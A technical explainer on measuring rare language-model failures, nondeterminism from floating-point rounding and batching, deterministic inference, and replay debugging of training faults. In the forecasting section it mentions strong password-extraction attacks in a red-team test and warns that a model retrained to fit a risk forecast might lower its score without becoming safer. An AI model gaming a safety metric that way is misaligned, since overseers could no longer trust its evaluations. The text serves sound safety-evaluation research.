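Reichherzer and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an openly available language model, to write safer code for comparing a password-like token with the correct one. The model fails when it writes a plain equality check, because the time the check takes can reveal part of the secret. In an ordinary test of 2,000 runs, both the original and the fine-tuned model typically produced no failures. This put an upper limit on both failure rates but could not show whether fine-tuning had helped. It took a few hundred thousand runs to show that the fine-tuned model failed less often.

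Their more efficient method, ALE, has three steps. To amplify the failure, they calculate how fine-tuning changed the log-probability of each possible next word, then shift the original model's log-probabilities in the opposite direction. The strength of the shift, α, is −1 for the fine-tuned model, 0 for the original, and positive for versions that fail more often than either. To locate a good α for measurement, they sample replies at several values and track how far the word probabilities have moved from the original model's, which doesn't require judging which replies fail. They pick the highest α before the failure rate seems to level off.

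The last step is to estimate the two rates from a single batch of replies at that α. Over part of the range, the logarithm of the failure rate is nearly linear in α. The share of failures in the batch gives one point on the line. The word probabilities within the failed replies give its slope, because they show how much more likely each failure becomes when α rises slightly. Extending the line to α = 0 and α = −1 gives the failure rates before and after fine-tuning. In the password example, 124 of the batch's 1,024 replies failed.

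Of 41 estimates, 37 came within a factor of three of rates that Reichherzer and colleagues had measured directly, at probabilities down to about 1 in 100,000. Estimates with errors of that size would still reveal a hundredfold improvement but could easily miss a halving. They also have no general proof of the straight line they observed. Their test covers one specified failure at a given prompt and requires the full word probabilities of both models, which customers of a hosted model rarely get.

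A comment on *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, which presents a related method, gives a hypothetical example of how such a line could mislead. Suppose a model insults people with either of two words, and amplification makes only one of them more common. A tester who extends the line back will estimate the rate of that word and miss the other, even if the other accounts for most of the insults. Reichherzer and colleagues met a similar problem in practice. When the model wrote whole functions, it failed in several ways, and amplification did not always reproduce them all. Importance sampling then produced some large errors, which the straight-line method avoided.

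### Estimating a failure that nobody has found

The methods described so far need at least one failure from some version of the system. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, asked whether a tester could estimate the probability of a failure without observing any. They define low-probability estimation as finding the chance that a randomly drawn input makes a model behave in a specified way, when that chance is too small to measure by direct sampling. They studied a very simple behaviour, in which a small model chooses one particular word as its most likely next word.

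"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" compared ways to estimate how likely a model is to produce a particular word, using words with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. It allowed each method 65,536 runs and checked the estimates against about 4.3 billion random samples. Two methods used importance sampling, searching for inputs that would produce the word. Another, quadratic logit decomposition, recorded the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, split each record into two parts, and recombined every first part with every second part. This turned a few tens of thousands of real records into billions of artificial ones, and the estimate was the share of the artificial records that would have produced the word. Both approaches beat direct sampling, and importance sampling was the most accurate.

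Wu and Hilton still think the approach that performed worse is worth pursuing, because some failures may have triggers that no search can find. An extreme case is a program that scrambles its input with a secure hash function. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output, but anyone can calculate the chance of that output by treating the scrambling as random. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* makes the same argument for advanced AI systems, which have too many possible inputs to search thoroughly. So far the evidence covers only single-word outputs from tiny models, which are much simpler than failures such as an agent deleting the wrong file.

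Recombining the two parts assumes that they are independent. When they are not, the estimate tends to be too high, according to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026). Parulekar and Liu instead applied multilevel splitting to the model's internal activity and found less bias. Splitting usually scored better when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, but the older method could score better when underestimates counted much more, because it tended to overestimate. A developer deciding whether a dangerous failure has gone has good reason to prefer overestimates.

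### Forecasting from near misses

Jones and colleagues forecast rare failures by measuring each test prompt's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that the prompt produces the unwanted behaviour. They convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), and keep the ten highest scores. These scores tend to lie near a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extending the line gives an estimate of the score that only one prompt in 100,000 would exceed, even if the test had just 1,000 prompts.

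They tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time. The test and the simulated deployment drew prompts from the same source, so these figures don't account for the kind of mismatch that threw off the calculator-hacking forecast.

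In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) later found conditions in which the forecast fails badly. They applied it to real WildChat prompts labeled "toxic" and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. Schwarzer and Niekum split the forecast's error into random noise, which is the same for every model apart from scale, and errors that depend on the model. The second kind may arise because the line is really a curve, or because deployment includes a rare kind of prompt that the test missed.

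They built an example of the second problem, in which a model had to keep a password secret and 0.32% of the prompts were unusually strong attacks. By the formula at the start of this section, a test of 44 prompts has a 13% chance of including at least one of these attacks. If it includes none, every high score comes from the milder prompts, and the line through those scores gives no information about the strong attacks.

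Schwarzer and Niekum retrained the model until its worst scores followed the line, which cut the squared error of the password forecasts about sixtyfold. They warn that a model trained this way might get a lower risk score without becoming safer. Their score covered only the first word of a reply, so the model could have learned to reveal the password later. They sampled 8,064 longer replies from one of the retrained models and found no leaks, while the original model had leaked the password in 388.

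### The limits of testing

For the most dangerous systems, even a large reduction in the number of runs may not be enough. Butler and Finelli considered a flight system with a permitted failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour flight. Such a system would fail about once every ten billion hours on average. A tester would expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

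They also examined whether a record of successful repairs could replace testing. In one experiment, a program's chance of failure per input fell from 98% after its first repair to 0.077% after its sixth. Engineers fit a curve called a reliability growth model to such data to predict the failure rate after the latest repair. By that curve, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the flight standard, and finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years of testing. For five other programs, the time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Each repair removes one of the more common bugs, so the next bug takes longer to appear.

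Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, looked at other kinds of evidence, including models of how a system's parts fail and records of good engineering practice. They concluded that combining the evidence lets an engineer demonstrate higher reliability, but not as high as the most critical systems require. These arguments apply to claims that a catastrophic failure will essentially never happen. Testing is still an option for failures as common as calculator hacking, which a few thousand realistic runs would reveal.

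In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, the cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Measuring their death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

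Even the shorter test would reject many good cars. A car exactly as safe as a human driver would cause three deaths on average over 275 million miles and would fail 95% of the time. A car twice as safe would still fail 78% of the time. Companies also update their software long before their cars have driven that far, and after each update they must decide how many of the earlier miles still count.

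## Why can the same model give different results on the same hardware?

Developers need many runs to measure a failure rate partly because language models sample their words at random. But a model can also give different answers to the same question at temperature zero, on the same chips and with every seed fixed. This happens because computers round the result of each addition, so a total can depend on the order in which they add the numbers.

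### How rounding changes an answer

Neural networks use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. Horace He explains the consequences in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025. With three significant digits, 1,230 + 23.4 comes to 1,250, because the exact sum, 1,253.4, needs five digits.

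A more extreme example is (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20, where 1e20 means 1 followed by 20 zeros. A Python floating-point number holds about 16 significant digits, so 0.1 + 1e20 rounds to 1e20, and subtracting 1e20 leaves 0. Computing 1e20 − 1e20 first and then adding 0.1 gives the correct answer, 0.1. He also added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

Language models usually work with far fewer digits. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. The two small numbers add up to 0.0043, which is more than half of the gap above 1, so if 1 is added last, the result rounds up to 1.0078. If 1 is added to 0.0016 first, the result rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 still gives 1. In the 32-bit format FP32, both orders give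 the same result.

Errors of this size matter when two possible next words are almost tied. In one run that Yuan and colleagues examined, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run of the same prompt, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. At temperature zero, the model therefore wrote "know" in the first run and "have" in the second. Each word a model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so the two runs had different inputs from then on.

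In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured how soon replies to the same request diverge. They ran 350 requests one at a time, then again on a server handling six requests per second. The two versions of a reply typically agreed for hundreds of tokens (words or pieces of words), and some agreed for all 512. After the first difference, most differed again almost immediately. Two long transcripts may therefore look very different to a developer even though a single near-tie between tokens made them diverge.

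### Threads that finish in a different order

Many people say the order changes because a GPU runs thousands of threads in parallel, and the order in which they finish can vary. Yuan and colleagues give this explanation, and He quotes it as an example of a common view he considers incomplete.

The same model can give different results on the same hardware when it uses atomic additions, in which many threads add to one running total as they finish. If 100 processor cores each add a number this way, the hardware ensures that every number is included but doesn't fix the order, so the rounding can differ each time.

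Programs that generate text with a language model rarely use atomic additions. They usually split a long sum into fixed pieces and combine the pieces in a fixed order, which is almost as fast. Horace He multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same bits every time, although the calculation was parallel and used floating-point numbers. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports tests of whole models, whose outputs also repeated exactly when the GPU type, software, number format and number of GPUs stayed the same, unless the software used atomic functions.

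Training relies on atomic additions more often, mainly in the backward pass, which works out how each weight should change. Attention is the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones. According to PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), a widely used fast attention routine is deterministic in the forward pass, but its backward pass uses atomic additions by default. The Chinese company DeepSeek removed atomic additions from the training of its V4 models. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), each processor adds its results in a separate area of memory, and the software then combines the areas in a fixed order. Thread timing also affects results on Huawei's Ascend chips, where deterministic computing is off by default, according to Huawei's *--deterministic*.

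### How other people's requests change the sum

Horace He traces most of the variation in generated text to server load. A server processes requests from many users together, in a batch, because this makes better use of the GPU. The batch size depends on how many people are using the service, and it changes while the model is writing a reply as other requests arrive and finish.

Small GPU programs called kernels carry out individual operations, such as multiplying matrices. They divide the work differently for small and large batches to keep the whole chip busy. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) illustrates this with a row of four numbers, a, b, c and d, and a chip with two processors. If the batch contains only that row, each processor adds two of the numbers, and the total is (a + b) + (c + d). If the batch contains four rows, each processor can add up whole rows, so the total for that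 row is ((a + b) + c) + d. The two totals can round differently, which can change the outcome of a near-tie later in the calculation.

Such a kernel lacks batch invariance, meaning that the result for one request depends on which other requests share the batch. He demonstrated this by multiplying one row of a matrix on its own and then as part of the full 2,048-row matrix. The two results for that row differed by as much as 1,669, where each value was a sum of 4,096 products of up to about a million in size. Each calculation gave the same result every time he repeated it.

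The server is deterministic if its input is taken to be all its users' requests together, since exactly the same set of requests produces the same replies. A single user cannot see or control the other requests, so to that user the replies vary at random. Servers with processors other than GPUs have the same problem because they also group requests.

A model's output can also depend on how the server divides up a single prompt. To save time, servers store intermediate results for text they have already processed. Suppose a kernel handles tokens in blocks of 32 and the server has stored results for the first 80 tokens of a 128-token prompt. Processing those 80 and the remaining 48 separately takes three blocks plus two, while processing all 128 together takes four. The blocks fall in different places, so the additions happen in a different order.

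He replaced the kernels for matrix multiplication, attention and a step that rescales the model's internal numbers with versions that always add in the same order. For attention, he had to fix the size of the pieces each sum is split into, instead of the number of pieces. A sum over 1,000 tokens is then always split into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, no matter how many tokens the server processes at once.

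To test the new kernels, he sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large openly available model, at temperature zero. With the ordinary kernels, the model produced 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City". With the batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 replies were identical.

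The experiment used one prompt and long replies, so it doesn't show how often load changes an answer that matters. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, tested this by running a smaller Qwen model on 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of load. The wording changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33. Accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. A developer looking only at the average score would have seen almost no effect, although one problem in 40 could pass or fail depending on how busy the server was.

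Batching can also change some models' results even without rounding. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few specialised parts of the network, called experts. *DiFR* (2025) points out that when experts have limited capacity, which experts process one user's token can depend on other users' tokens. Adding numbers in a fixed order does not remove that dependence.

### The cost of repeatable replies

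He's deterministic kernels were slower than the ordinary ones. In a test with 1,000 short replies from an 8-billion-parameter model, the standard software took 26 seconds and the first deterministic version took 55. An improved attention kernel cut the deterministic version's time to 42 seconds, about 62% longer than the standard software took.

He built his version on vLLM, an open-source engine for running language models. Within weeks, a rival engine, SGLang, added a deterministic mode. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that this mode is 34% slower on average with SGLang's two faster attention options. In one test of 50 trials, the normal mode gave up to 18 different outputs, while the deterministic mode gave only one.

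Later studies found larger slowdowns on busy servers. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests at once in SGLang and measured 931 tokens per second in normal mode. When just one request needed a deterministic reply, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the rate fell to 415. Zhao and colleagues found that batch-invariant kernels cut the throughput of a vLLM server by up to 74%. Xin and colleagues found that the deterministic modes of the two engines took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the normal modes. The highest figures came from overloaded servers with growing queues, so the slowdown is smaller at moderate load.

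Much of this slowdown is avoidable. Gond and colleagues' software, LLM-42, generates text at full speed and then recomputes short stretches of it in batches of a fixed shape. If a token differs, it returns to the last one that matched and continues from there. More than half of the requests never need this correction, and users who do not need repeatable replies see almost no slowdown.

CoRun, by Zhao and colleagues, instead processes each prompt alone and then pads every batch to the same size, 256 in their tests, so that fast ordinary kernels always add numbers in the same order. It produced 15% to 324% more text in the same time than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. It suits a busy server best, because on a quiet one most of the batch is padding.

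Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that results vary when the engine switches between kernels or changes their settings as the batch grows. Their system, Detent, fixes those choices in advance for each kind of traffic. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the normal modes. But replies stay identical only while the settings do, and settings tuned for light traffic could produce different wording from those tuned for heavy traffic. These settings therefore belong in the record of a failure too.

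Deterministic replies are still not standard, even though producing them now slows models down less. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes the engine's batch-invariant mode as a beta version and lists the models on which developers have checked it. DeepSeek built batch-invariant kernels into V4 and reports little loss of speed. New kernels, including those that language models now write, can make replies nondeterministic again. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) proposes rejecting any AI-written kernel that is not batch-invariant.

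If a company turns on determinism only for debugging, it may be unable to replay a failure that has already happened. Suppose the failure was the eight replies out of 1,000 that said "New York City". Under batch-invariant kernels the model gives the same reply every time, so either every rerun would show the failure or none would. To repeat the original run, the company would need either the batches from that run or a server that was already deterministic at the time.

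### More digits

Rounding errors shrink when the computer keeps more digits, so higher precision also makes replies more stable. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero on 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. Precision mattered most for a model that writes long chains of reasoning. Across the set-ups, its accuracy on 30 competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points, or nearly three problems, in the 16-bit format BF16, but did not vary in the 32-bit format FP32.

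On a larger set of mathematics problems, more than 90% of the same model's replies diverged somewhere across the 12 set-ups in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. But FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues propose a compromise called LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. It used 34% less memory than FP32 and kept divergence below 3.4%.

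Batch-invariant kernels prevent a changed reply on a fixed set-up, whereas higher precision only makes one less likely. A developer who uses these kernels and moves a model from four GPUs to two may still get different text, because the GPUs add up their partial results in a different order. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) solves this by arranging the additions in a binary tree that stays the same however many GPUs share the work. A different type of GPU can still change the result. Higher precision may therefore be more useful than batch-invariant kernels to a developer who has only a customer's prompt and unfamiliar hardware.

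### When sampling and training software disagree

Companies often use two programs in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs. One generates replies quickly, and the other uses the probability of each reply to calculate how to change the model's weights. Both programs run the same weights but add numbers in different orders, so they compute slightly different probabilities for the same reply.

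These differences can build up over a long reply. If the two programs disagreed by 0.1% on every token, always in the same direction, their probabilities for a 1,000-token reply would differ by a factor of 2.7. In one set of training runs by Xin and colleagues, the standard training software exactly matched the sampling engine's probability on 1.0% to 47.7% of tokens.

The mismatch can ruin training. In He's experiment, the model's reward collapsed partway through. Training went smoothly when he either corrected for the mismatch by importance sampling or removed it by making the two programs agree to the last bit.

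Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, blame the mismatch on BF16's low precision. They switched to FP16, another 16-bit format, which can represent numbers eight times closer together but covers a narrower range. This nearly removed the mismatch and made training more stable across various models and algorithms.

Xin and colleagues later repeated one of those experiments in BF16. With standard software, the reward fell from 0.733 to 0.436 over about 200 steps. When the two programs matched exactly, training stayed stable and the reward reached 0.843. The damage in this experiment therefore came from the disagreement between the programs, which FP16 reduces, rather than from BF16 itself.

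In mixture-of-experts models, a tiny numerical difference can send a token to a different expert, which makes the difference much larger. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that higher precision does not guarantee the same choice of experts. Developers can record which experts were used during sampling and reuse those choices in training, but this requires storing them.

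Qi and colleagues point out that training improves the model as it runs in the training software, but users get their replies from the sampling engine. This mismatch also affects developers investigating a failed reply. If they load the weights into the training software, they are testing a slightly different system from the one that produced the reply, and a failure that depends on a near-tie may not appear.

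### Training runs with the same seed

Small differences can grow during training because each update starts from the weights the previous one produced. In 2020, Pham, Qian and colleagues measured this effect on image classifiers in *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*. They trained one network 16 times with the same data, code, software, GPU type and seeds.

The 16 models had accuracies between 77.3% and 80.2%. The range was far wider for pictures of camels, where one model recognised 19 of the 21 test images and another only 8. Camels varied the most of the 100 classes, but a developer who had retrained the weaker model with a patch for camels could have seen a large improvement that came only from rounding.

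Pham and colleagues identify several causes besides atomic additions. Software that loads data in parallel can change the order of the training examples. Some libraries also time several algorithms at the start of a run and keep the fastest, which may not be the same one each time. For one small network, fixing the seeds cut the largest gap in accuracy between runs from 90.4 to 1.2 percentage points. For the largest network, the gap was 2.8 points before and 2.9 after. Of 901 researchers and practitioners in a survey, 83.8% did not know or were unsure that results can vary between runs when seeds are fixed.

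Those experiments used software from 2019 and earlier, and some large training runs can now be repeated exactly. LMSYS reports two reinforcement learning runs of an 8-billion-parameter model with identical curves. To get them, the developers had to change settings in several libraries and go back to an older version of the attention software.

The main frameworks offer settings for making results repeatable, but with conditions. PyTorch's documentation warns that results may differ between releases and platforms even with identical seeds. TensorFlow, Google's framework, guarantees identical trained weights only if the hardware and software also stay the same. NVIDIA's *Deterministic Training and Reproducibility*, which covers the company's TAO training toolkit, says that exact repetition cannot be guaranteed for every model. Intel's *Primitive Attributes* describes a similar mode for a library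 of basic neural network operations.

| Software | What the setting provides | What it does not guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | Uses deterministic versions of operations and stops with an error if none exists | The same results on another release or platform, or on a CPU instead of a GPU; an optional warning-only mode lets nondeterministic operations run |
| TensorFlow | The same trained weights and the same outputs on every run | Anything if the seeds, hardware or software environment differ |
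| NVIDIA TAO | Less nondeterminism in training | Exact repetition for operations with no deterministic version, or after a change in GPU model, number of GPUs or library version |
| Intel oneDNN | Identical bits when an operation runs again on the same platform | The same bits on another platform |
| Huawei Ascend | The same output when an operation runs again with the same hardware and input | Speed, since the setting often slows operations down |
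| vLLM batch-invariant mode | Replies that do not depend on batch size or the order of requests | Correct behaviour on untested models, or when several GPUs exchange data of certain unusual sizes |

Of these settings, only vLLM's is meant to stop other users' requests from affecting a reply. The others make an operation repeatable only when its input stays the same, and changing the batch changes the input. A developer can therefore switch on PyTorch's deterministic algorithms, fix every seed and still get varying replies from a busy server.

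### What a repeatable run is worth

A developer who can repeat a failed run exactly can add logging, stop at any step and change one thing at a time. In training, exact repetition also helps engineers distinguish a software fault from a faulty chip. These are good reasons to accept the overhead of determinism while debugging, even if a company does without it in normal service.

Repeating a run exactly gives no information about how often the failure happens. At temperature zero on a deterministic engine, 3,000 runs of one prompt amount to a single test because they all give the same result. Applying the rule of three to them would give an unjustified upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate. The result also doesn't apply to nearby prompts, as Angell and colleagues' tests of rewording showed.

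To measure a failure rate, the developer has to vary the prompts, the seeds or both. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) distinguishes seeds, which control the random choice of words, from deterministic kernels and batch invariance, which control the arithmetic. SGLang and vLLM accept a seed with each request, so a developer can run 3,000 different seeds, count the failures and then replay any of them exactly. Yuan and colleagues recommend many sampled runs with error bars when compute allows, and FP32 when only one run at temperature zero is possible. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) opposes deterministic inference as a goal, arguing that the variation in a model's outputs is valuable. That is a reason to sample widely, but exact replay remains just as useful for finding a fault.

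Exact replay is least reliable for testing whether retraining fixed a failure. If the failure depended on a near-tie between two words, almost any change to the weights could make the model choose the other word. The model would then pass on every rerun of the old prompt, even if retraining hadn't addressed the cause and it still failed just as often on similar prompts.

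## How is a rare fault in a training run traced by replay?

A training run can go wrong after weeks of normal progress, and repeating it from the beginning would take weeks more. Developers therefore save copies of the run's state, called checkpoints, at regular intervals and rerun only the stretch around the fault.

### What a checkpoint has to hold

To replay a run exactly from a checkpoint, the training program needs the weights, the optimiser's state, its place in the training data, the order of the remaining examples and the current state of every random number generator. Most training programs use an optimiser such as Adam, which sets the size of each change to the weights from running averages of earlier gradients (the calculated directions of improvement). Without those averages, the first updates after a restart differ from the original ones. Restarting a random number generator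 from its seed would repeat the numbers from the start of the run instead of those that followed the checkpoint. The operations also have to be deterministic, or rounding differences will gradually make the rerun diverge from the original.

In 2022, Xu, Liu and colleagues pointed out in *Checkpointing and Deterministic Training for Deep Learning* that the checkpoint functions in popular frameworks saved little more than the weights. Their tool, DETrain, also saves the states of the random number generators and the number of completed steps. To avoid storing the shuffled dataset, which can be very large, it goes back to the start of the program and repeats only the shuffling, skipping the slow calculations. DETrain also gives each training example its own random number generator. When parallel threads share one, the numbers an example gets depend on which thread draws from it first, even if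 the seed is fixed.

Researchers trained 29 models twice from the beginning and four times from checkpoints, and for each model all six runs ended with identical weights. Making the runs reproducible increased training time by an average of about 15% in PyTorch and 46% in TensorFlow.

Xu and colleagues also used DETrain on an image classifier whose accuracy collapsed after about an hour of training. In two ordinary runs with the same starting weights and seed, accuracy collapsed after 62,500 steps in one and never collapsed in the other. With DETrain, it reliably collapsed at step 54,500. Gradients were very large around that step, and lowering the learning rate (which scales each update) shortly beforehand prevented the collapse. In an ordinary run, this would have been weak evidence that the lower rate helped, since one run had avoided the collapse without it. Because the DETrain run was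 deterministic, the lower rate must have made the difference, although some other small disturbance might have worked as well.

### Recording random numbers instead of fixing them

Chen, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Training Reproducible Deep Learning Models*, developed a different method after interviewing 20 practitioners at Huawei. The practitioners disliked fixed seeds because varied runs expose more faults in testing, and because an unlucky seed might produce a worse model. But they struggled to reproduce the faults that varied runs exposed. The method lets every run draw fresh random numbers and records them.

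Researchers first train a model twice with the same code, data and software, and compare the two runs' losses (the errors that training reduces) and predictions. Two versions of LeNet-5, a small network that reads handwritten digits, disagreed on 48 of 2,500 test images. The researchers then profile a run. One program lists the calls to the operating system, which shows where random numbers enter. Another lists the calls to the training framework, which the researchers check against NVIDIA's list of nondeterministic functions. For LeNet-5, they found a function that used atomic additions and replaced it with a deterministic version.

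The researchers then train the model again while a small piece of software intercepts each request for random bytes and saves the bytes it receives. During the replay, the software returns the saved bytes in the same order. The record for LeNet-5 is only 13 kilobytes. If the replay still differs from the original, the researchers keep profiling the program until the two match or they reach an operation that has no deterministic version.

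Six open-source image classifiers matched exactly from run to run with the standard patches. A commercial Huawei model that forecasts energy use matched only with an experimental patch for one of its functions. The method lengthened training of the open-source models by 24% to 114%, mainly because the deterministic operations are slower. Recording the random numbers had no significant effect on training time.

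Both groups worked with single GPUs. A large language model trains on thousands of chips for months, so a faulty chip is a much more likely explanation when something goes wrong.

### When a chip returns a wrong number

Silent data corruption occurs when a chip returns a wrong result without reporting an error. Manufacturing defects and ageing components can cause it. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in a GPU's circuits and found that a result could turn into zero, infinity or "not a number", or have some of its bits flipped. Most results with flipped bits had more than one.

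The chips combine their gradients at every step, so corruption in one chip's gradient can affect the whole model. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) notes that Meta reported six incidents of silent data corruption in a 54-day training run. Google expected one every week or two when training its first Gemini models, according to *Gemini* (2023).

Recomputing the suspicious step can distinguish a faulty chip from a software fault if the software is deterministic and the step starts from the same state.

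| Result of repeating the step | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The wrong value disappears on the same chips | A chip that fails intermittently |
| The wrong value returns on the same chips but not on others | A chip with a defect that this calculation triggers |
| The wrong value returns on any chips | The code, the data or the state of the model |

Google built this test into the training of Gemini 2.5. In earlier large runs, engineers could take many hours to find a faulty machine, and then had to repeat many steps that it might have corrupted. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a system that immediately repeats any step with suspicious measurements. To find the faulty chip, the system also compares checksums, short codes calculated from each chip's intermediate results. It usually identifies the chip within minutes of its first errors.

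The system replayed about 0.25% of the steps, and 6% of those replays confirmed a hardware fault, or about one confirmed corruption in every 6,700 steps. Nearly all the alarms were false, but each required the system to repeat only one step. Replays and rollbacks to debug the model itself took up far more, about 4.5% of all computed steps.

This approach repeats a step only if it looks suspicious, so it can miss faults. Google's 6% doesn't measure how many corruptions its system missed. *TrainSDC* (2026) tested a detector that triggers a replay before the optimiser changes the weights. It caught 71% of the faults that researchers injected into one small language model's forward pass (the calculation of its predictions) and 63% in another. When a fault corrupted only ten numbers, the detector caught just over 40% in each model. It raised only one false alarm in 1,628 clean steps, so a developer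 could probably use a more sensitive setting.

### Finding one bad machine among thousands

ByteDance uses replay only after simpler remedies have failed. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes its system, ByteRobust, which first removes any machine that monitoring or diagnostic tests find faulty. If the tests find nothing, it restarts the run in case the problem was temporary. If the run fails again, it undoes recent code changes, and if that doesn't work, it tries replay. In 19 large training jobs, removing machines on the basis of live monitoring resolved 32.52% of failures, restarting resolved 22.70%, undoing code changes resolved 9.20%, and 1.23% needed replay.

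The replay divides each copy of the model among machines the same way the job does, but uses fewer layers and fewer copies, so small groups of machines can run it separately. Wan and colleagues give an example with 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23. In the first round, each group has four consecutive machines, and the fault appears in the group with machines 12 to 15. In the second round, each group has four machines numbered six apart, and the fault appears in the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19. Only machine 13 belongs to both groups, so ByteRobust removes it.

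This works if only one machine is faulty, which is usual at ByteDance, and if the fault appears in both rounds. A fault that appears in half of the replays would appear in both rounds only a quarter of the time. In one case, engineers needed more than eight hours of stress testing to find machines with an intermittent fault. NVIDIA's diagnostic tool detected only 70% of silent corruption in ByteDance's clusters.

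When the loss becomes "not a number", ByteRobust also tests the machines more directly by having each one train the same reference model for one step, with the same weights and input. Healthy machines produce results that are identical to the last bit, so a machine with a different result is faulty.

The earlier remedies give less reliable evidence of a cause. If the run succeeds after ByteRobust undoes a code change, the system attributes the failure to the code, even if the real cause was an intermittent hardware fault that did not recur. ByteRobust is designed to tolerate such mistakes because its main purpose is to get thousands of idle GPUs working again.

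### Why the loss suddenly jumps

A loss spike is a sudden jump in a model's loss during training. In 2022, Google saw about 20 of them while training PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters. According to *COPUS* (2026), engineers went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike and skipped the batch of data that had triggered it.

The data alone could not have caused the spikes, although the success of this remedy suggests that they did. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Google's PaLM team trained on the same batches from different checkpoints, and the spikes did not recur. The weights and the optimiser state when the spikes occurred must also have made the model vulnerable.

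Later work supports this. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on an open language model, found that batches with spikes often contained long repeated sequences of words. However, the same sequence could cause a spike in a large model but not in a small one, or stop causing one after the developers reshuffled the data. Filtering out such text made spikes less frequent but did not eliminate them. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traced two spikes at the start of training to similar text, such as a single token repeated throughout the model's input.

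The starting checkpoint can affect whether a replay reproduces a fault, as happened with the largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026). Near step 199,555, the model's loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18, and the run resumed from the checkpoint at step 199,500. Of six attempts that reached step 199,538, five spiked there or within four steps. Engineers then restarted from step 196,000, and the run passed the same point normally. If the longer rerun used the same data, it had brought the model to a slightly different state. Such differences can arise when a run is not fully deterministic, and the variation among the six attempts suggests that this one was not.

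Spikes appeared a few hundred steps later, so the rollback had not removed the underlying problem. Near step 200,520, the run restarted from the same checkpoint more than forty times and got past that point only after a rollback to step 200,000. The developers set no limit on these automatic restarts because repeated failures at one step alert an engineer to a bad checkpoint.

Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues deliberately produced spikes by training small models at high learning rates. Skipping the batches that triggered a spike and restoring the optimiser's earlier state only delayed the next one. In five pairs of runs with matching seeds, adding adjustable scale factors to certain layers greatly reduced the spikes. The runs in each pair differed only in these scale factors, so the comparison is better evidence about the cause than a successful restart.

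They also found a slower failure, in which the loss rises late in training and never recovers. A language model gives each possible next token a score, and only the differences between scores affect its predictions. During long training, Adam can make all the scores drift together. This would be harmless in exact arithmetic, but the 16-bit format BF16 can only represent multiples of 0.5 between 64 and 128. If scores of 1.0 and 1.2 both rise by 100, BF16 rounds both to 101, and the difference between them is lost.

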